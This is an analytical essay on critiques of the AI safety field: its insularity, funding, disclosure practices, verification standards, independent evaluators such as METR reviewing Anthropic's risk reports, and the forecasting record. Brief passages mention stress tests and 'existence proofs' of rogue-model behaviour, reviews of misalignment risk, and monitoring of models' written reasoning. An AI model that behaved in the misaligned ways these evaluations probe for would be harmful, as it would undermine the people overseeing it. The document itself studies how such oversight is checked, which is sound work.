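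Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. They gathered 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, most from a list of 35 labs and from individual researchers. One of them read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper to categories of risk and remedy. They highlighted seven kinds of risk that are similar across the two literatures, including poor interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They also found at least five overlapping kinds of remedy, most strikingly methods for learning what people value.

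Ethics and safety research differ in some ways even under the headings they share. Ethics researchers want explanations that help to hold a system accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want to understand the system well enough to stop it failing. Ethics papers often involve the people a system affects, but safety papers almost never do. Safety researchers also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method ethics researchers had not taken up. Over the years, the wording of safety abstracts has moved closer to that of ethics abstracts, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone sound the same.

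The two analyses suggest that safety and ethics researchers overlap more in the problems they study than in the people they work with. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports something similar from experts in and around both fields. One said that the methods differ but "the mental structure is the same". The same expert described how hard it was to get into human-centred AI, so safety isn't the only field that is difficult to enter. Another complaint was that safety predominates even at events meant for both fields, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

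### Insularity, and a reader's reply

Eight of McLean's 17 AI safety experts thought their own field too insular. Some regretted how quickly it dismissed AI ethics, while others criticized its distance from universities, its neglect of the social sciences, or jargon such as "p(doom)". Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, pointed out that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a great test of whether anyone can align it, so people in AI safety and AI ethics often want the same thing in practice.

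Celia Ford's article for Transformer gives everyday examples of insularity in AI safety. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team, told her it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. The AI Alignment Forum requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and working professionally on alignment isn't enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine learning venues, one of the common answers was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". This insularity also leads to duplicated work, and researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

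Some of Ford's evidence suggests that the field isn't closed. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and an interpretability researcher at Harvard called safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Few applicants get in, but that doesn't make the programme closed unless it selects for agreement. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's biggest donors, is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication that criticizes the field's insularity. That suggests some tolerance of criticism, but also that it is hard to find critics the donor doesn't fund.

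A reader responded with counterexamples in the comments on Transformer's article. The reader wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The UK's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to attract traditional academics, and could fund only half the projects it wanted to. The people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had collaborated closely with those behind *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known sceptical alternative.

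The reader gives no sources for the items on this list, and some are better evidence than others. Sponsoring a conference shows that the community gives money to outsiders, which nobody disputed. The conference papers matter more, because they expose the work to reviewers who are independent of the community. But the reader adds that the remaining scholars don't publish because their research doesn't interest academics, which concedes part of Ford's point. The collaboration with sceptics is the best answer to the charge that the community is closed, but it is a single case.

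Another reader thought the critique was a few years out of date. Before ChatGPT, training programmes recruited mostly among effective altruists and rationalists (the movement around LessWrong), because they were the people interested. Now BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, buys advertisements on LinkedIn. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the growth in government funding, which supports this reader's view because a national institute answers to people outside the movement. The same reader asked how AI safety's insularity compares with academia's. Nobody seems to have measured this, and without a comparison, calling AI safety insular does little to distinguish it from any other field.

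"Closed" looks like a fair description of the AI safety community around 2020, but a poor one of the whole field now. It still fits some parts of the field, especially the forums and the small organizations that hire through friends.

### From coherence to monoculture

The claim has grown since 2024. The Science & Justice Research Center advertised Ahmed's May 2025 talk as *Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself: AI Safety and the Rise of Epistemic Monoculture*. An epistemic monoculture is a field in which one set of assumptions and methods crowds out the others. The term appears only in the title, and the talk's summary repeats the 2024 abstract nearly word for word, so any new evidence for a monoculture is presumably in Ahmed's interviews with alignment researchers.

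Later writers have used the study in different ways. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it for an epistemic culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking, where Ahmed and her colleagues had written more cautiously of claims that were "gaining influence". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more careful. They cite the study for the sociological differences that their own analysis leaves out, and add that nobody has produced an equivalent account of AI ethics. (Their bibliography lists it three times, as a preprint, as forthcoming and as published.)

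Ahmed et al. deliberately left out the parallel communities, so their study cannot show that one approach is crowding out others. It is also unclear whether the supposed monoculture is within AI safety or in research on AI's harms as a whole. McLean's interviews count against the first possibility. Conference papers count against the second, since Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 on ethics alone and 2,874 on safety alone. Money and government attention may be much less evenly divided, and a monoculture could arise there first.

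The usual remedy, bringing AI ethics and AI safety together, carries a similar risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams, and Roytburg and Miller want joint benchmarks and conference tracks. But *Studying People to Study AI* warns that unifying the two fields from the top down could lead to "epistemic collapse" and academic gatekeeping. If the safety groups have most of the money when the fields merge, their assumptions are most likely to survive.

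## Whether these practices weaken the field's claims, and how AI safety researchers reply

Ahmed and her colleagues end their abstract by calling an understanding of the community's culture "crucial to evaluating these claims". That leaves open how knowing about a culture should change anyone's confidence in what its members believe. The argument they seem to have in mind can be reconstructed like this, though they might put it differently:

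1. The field's practices reward people who accept its starting assumptions.
2. The usual checks on such a group, namely peer review, disclosure of funding and outside critics, are weak in this field.
3. So agreement inside the field is weaker evidence than it looks.

Agreement among experts would be weaker evidence if they took their views from one another or if the field excluded people who disagreed. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to call AI an extinction risk if it is one than if it isn't. If ten experts reach that view independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that AI is an extinction risk by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them took the view from the tenth, the odds only double. If the group admits nobody who disagrees, its agreement doesn't change the odds. Real communities fall somewhere between these cases.

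The argument does not bear on the field's reasoning, because someone with time to work through Carlsmith's premises can judge them without counting how many people accept them. But a senator who asks a room of guests for their p(doom) is relying on their judgment, and needs to know how many of their opinions are independent.

Ahmed has made stronger statements in interviews, and they don't follow from this argument. She told Hendrix that the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety was leading policymakers towards rules that might change nothing. She gave the example of bioweapons, saying that instructions have been online since the internet began and that nobody knows whether AI will ever produce such an attack. On Overthink she added that an attacker would still need a laboratory and reagents. This is an argument about the size of the risk, and its strength doesn't depend on any study of the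 forums. "Manufactured" also suggests that someone created the urgency on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with her finding that most of the people she interviewed were earnest.

### Rewards for agreement

In a comment on Transformer's article about insularity, a reader who runs an AI safety programme described how a field can unintentionally come to reward agreement. Funders want a certain number of people to move into full-time safety work, so programmes shape their message to appeal to a particular mindset. People who keep hearing that their research matters may then lose the ability to judge whether it does.

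However, the Open Philanthropy prizes went mostly to essays that disputed part of the case for alarm, and McLean's experts disagreed on many points. The pressure to agree is probably strongest on whether the problem is worth devoting a career to, and weaker on how likely disaster is.

The first premise is true of most disciplines. Climate science attracts people who already think the climate matters, but its consensus is still strong evidence because outsiders can check the measurements. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

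### Disclosure

Research paid for by the tobacco industry comes with disclosures. When Ahmed presented the work at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether the AI safety community had a similar culture. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had found "a hard opposite". She and some colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to leave out or play down a connection to effective altruism.

She didn't say how often they had seen this, or whether other users objected. She also switched from discussing money to discussing membership, and the field's record on money is better. The Princeton team could use the FTX Future Fund's grants as a guide to the field because the fund had published them.

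Not disclosing membership in effective altruism is harder to judge. An advocate might have an innocent reason for leaving it out, since some listeners will reject a sound argument because they dislike the movement. But a legislator who hears the same warning from a think tank and a professor would want to know if both got it from the same reading group, because hiding the connection makes one opinion look like two independent ones.

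The closest parallel to tobacco is an AI company that pays for research into the safety of its own products. Navaie, who cites Ahmed and her colleagues, would require researchers to disclose their funders, their conflicts of interest, and any access to models, data or computing power that an outsider repeating the work wouldn't have. The rule on access suits AI better than the tobacco rules do, because a company can influence research without paying for it, by choosing who may study its unreleased models.

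### Verification

Navaie's requirement on funding is part of a proposed code of eight principles for alignment research. Under the code, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish negative results, have a separate team try to refute any major safety claim, and keep an updated list of what they don't know. The requirements would increase with the stakes, so exploratory work would only need to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest, while research used to justify releasing a model would normally have to meet all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous material, but a named committee would have to sign a public record of the decision.

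Navaie looked for five practices in ten alignment papers to see how far current work falls short. Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other safety tests, two about mechanistic interpretability, and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
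| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

The intervals are wide because Navaie sampled only ten papers. None of them had independent verification, but the upper end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval is 27.8 per cent, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could still have it. Navaie also coded all ten alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have scored them the same way. A full study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

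The zero is also less damning than it looks. Navaie looked for a citation to a replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study. Audits and red-teaming can happen before publication, but a paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, since other teams usually replicate a result after reading about it. The pilot also has no comparison group, and Navaie says independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI too. The case for a stricter standard in alignment rests on the stakes, because a failure rate of one in a thousand is excellent for most software but could be unacceptable if the failure is a catastrophe.

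The nine papers that discuss their limits count in the field's favour, though Navaie's standard was easy to meet. A separate audit of eight papers found almost none of the structured uncertainty registers or quantified statements of remaining risk specified in the code. Alignment researchers acknowledge in prose that they might be wrong, but they seldom quantify the possible error.

All this evidence is about claims that some method makes AI safer or reveals what a model is doing, whereas critics of the field mostly doubt that AI is dangerous. Weak verification undermines the claims about methods, but it also gives more reason to worry about AI, because nobody has checked that the safety methods work. This is why Navaie can be so critical of the field's standards while sharing its concern about catastrophe.

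Claims about the dangers of AI used to be almost impossible to check, but this is becoming easier. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, examines how technical experiments such as stress tests and "existence proofs" make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible. An existence proof requires only one case of a model showing the worrying behaviour, and anyone with access to the model can try to reproduce the result. It doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur outside the experiment.

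### Outside assessors

AI companies have started letting outsiders check their safety claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI announced arrangements with METR and three other organizations.

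METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

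Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for the November review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.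 He is also right about authority, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Still, METR's disclosure is a good counterexample to Ahmed's "hard opposite", since few scientific papers mention their authors' friendships.

Gyges is concerned with METR's independence from Anthropic, but the argument from culture also needs assessors who are independent of the AI safety community. METR's disagreements with companies are weaker evidence of that. When METR tells a company that it hasn't ruled out disaster, METR disagrees with the company but not with the community's usual assumptions. Its agreement that current risks are low is better evidence that it doesn't simply favour alarm. Accenture is further from the community, as is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which is in early discussions with Anthropic. If assessors like these reached the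 same conclusions as METR from the same evidence, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than another review from the same research centre.

### What the forecasting record supports

Forecasts are easier to check than most of the field's claims, because some of the predicted dates have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

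The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of Grace's survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, though many readers had considered it an extreme scenario. Events moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described.

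Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he is an insider assessing forecasts that include his own side's, and he chose which ones to score. But he is frank about his own failures, including having given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

This counts against one version of the critics' case. Ahmed had seen the community as a way to study AI hype, but people who took the supposed hype seriously were closer to the truth about AI capabilities than most of those who dismissed it.

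The record is much less useful for judging the risk of extinction. That risk is roughly the chance that people build AGI, times the chance that they then lose control of it, times the chance that losing control kills everyone. If these chances are, for illustration, 20, 15 and 50 per cent, the risk is 1.5 per cent. If faster progress raises the first to 60 per cent, the risk triples to 4.5 per cent, but Todd's evidence is barely relevant to the other two, which could move in either direction. Rapid progress leaves less time to work on safety, while each year of using capable models without a catastrophe is weak evidence that people can stay in control.

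Someone can also predict AI's capabilities correctly but misjudge its effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who had predicted economic upheaval directly from benchmark scores would have been wrong.

Sceptics of extinction risk have also lost some support. They could point to the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, who were much less worried than the experts, but superforecasters have since done worst at predicting AI progress. Their estimate of the risk now deserves less weight if they based it on slow progress, but not if they based it on people noticing trouble and responding.

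### Turning the argument on its critics

One objection is that the social origin of a belief doesn't make it false. A student may come to fear AI after joining a campus group for the free pizza, and AI may still be dangerous. This doesn't refute the reconstructed argument, which is about how much weight other people should give the student's opinion. The objection is stronger against anyone who uses the study to dismiss the danger, because they would need to show what is wrong with the arguments that AI is dangerous, as Ahmed tries to do with bioweapons.

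The same analysis applies to the critics. Burrell told Hendrix that she had looked for papers about power in AI that were having trouble getting published, and that the contributors to the special issue then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called this a "supportive" form of peer review. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers were too negative about a community or generalized too much about people, and Metcalf took these complaints as pressure not to criticize the powerful.

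Metcalf may be right about some of those reviewers, but a good reviewer might also write "you are generalizing too much" about a study that treats several communities as one. He didn't say which papers had drawn the complaint, so it may have had nothing to do with Ahmed and her colleagues. Still, they published in an issue where authors with similar concerns checked one another's work, much as forum users do. If that practice lowers the credibility of AI safety research, it must lower their study's a little too.

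This doesn't answer the criticism of AI safety, since two groups can both have weak checks. But it does suggest treating the study's claims differently depending on how easily outsiders can test them. Anyone can read the forums and the prize rules to see whether Ahmed and her colleagues described them correctly. The claim that the communities have merged into one depends more on the researchers' interpretation, so a hostile reviewer would have been useful there.

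Ahmed proposed on Overthink that interviewers ask the field's leading figures what we would lose if they are wrong. Her answer was money, resources, time and careers. The question is fair, and critics should have to answer it too. If critics are wrong about the danger, the loss could be far larger, though that alone doesn't make the danger likely.

### Replies and self-criticism

AI safety researchers have barely replied to the article. Someone shared it on LessWrong, where it drew three comments, none of which discussed its argument. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't work out the main point, the person who had posted the link answered that they hadn't written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting abstracts for the site. This is weak evidence for the charge that the field ignores outsiders, because plenty of link posts get no attention.

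People in and around the field have made similar criticisms for their own reasons, so these shouldn't count as replies. Before the Princeton team began its study, Cremer and Kemp had objected that existential risk research builds one group's values into its definitions. According to Navaie, Nora Ammann asked in a series of LessWrong posts what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. Navaie wants to turn such questions into enforceable rules. On the EA Forum, one contributor complained that many effective altruists had never heard the case against language models leading to AGI, and that some openly mocked people who made it. Another answered that people in the movement had published extensively on AGI in academic journals.

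Another EA Forum contributor is very worried about existential risk from AI but sympathizes with the sceptics' view that estimates of that risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They don't think "speculative" should be an insult, but they worry that other people will use any exception made for AI. The contributor thinks vaccine bans would be a more likely result than careful AI regulation if governments stopped insisting on norms such as peer review and reproducibility.
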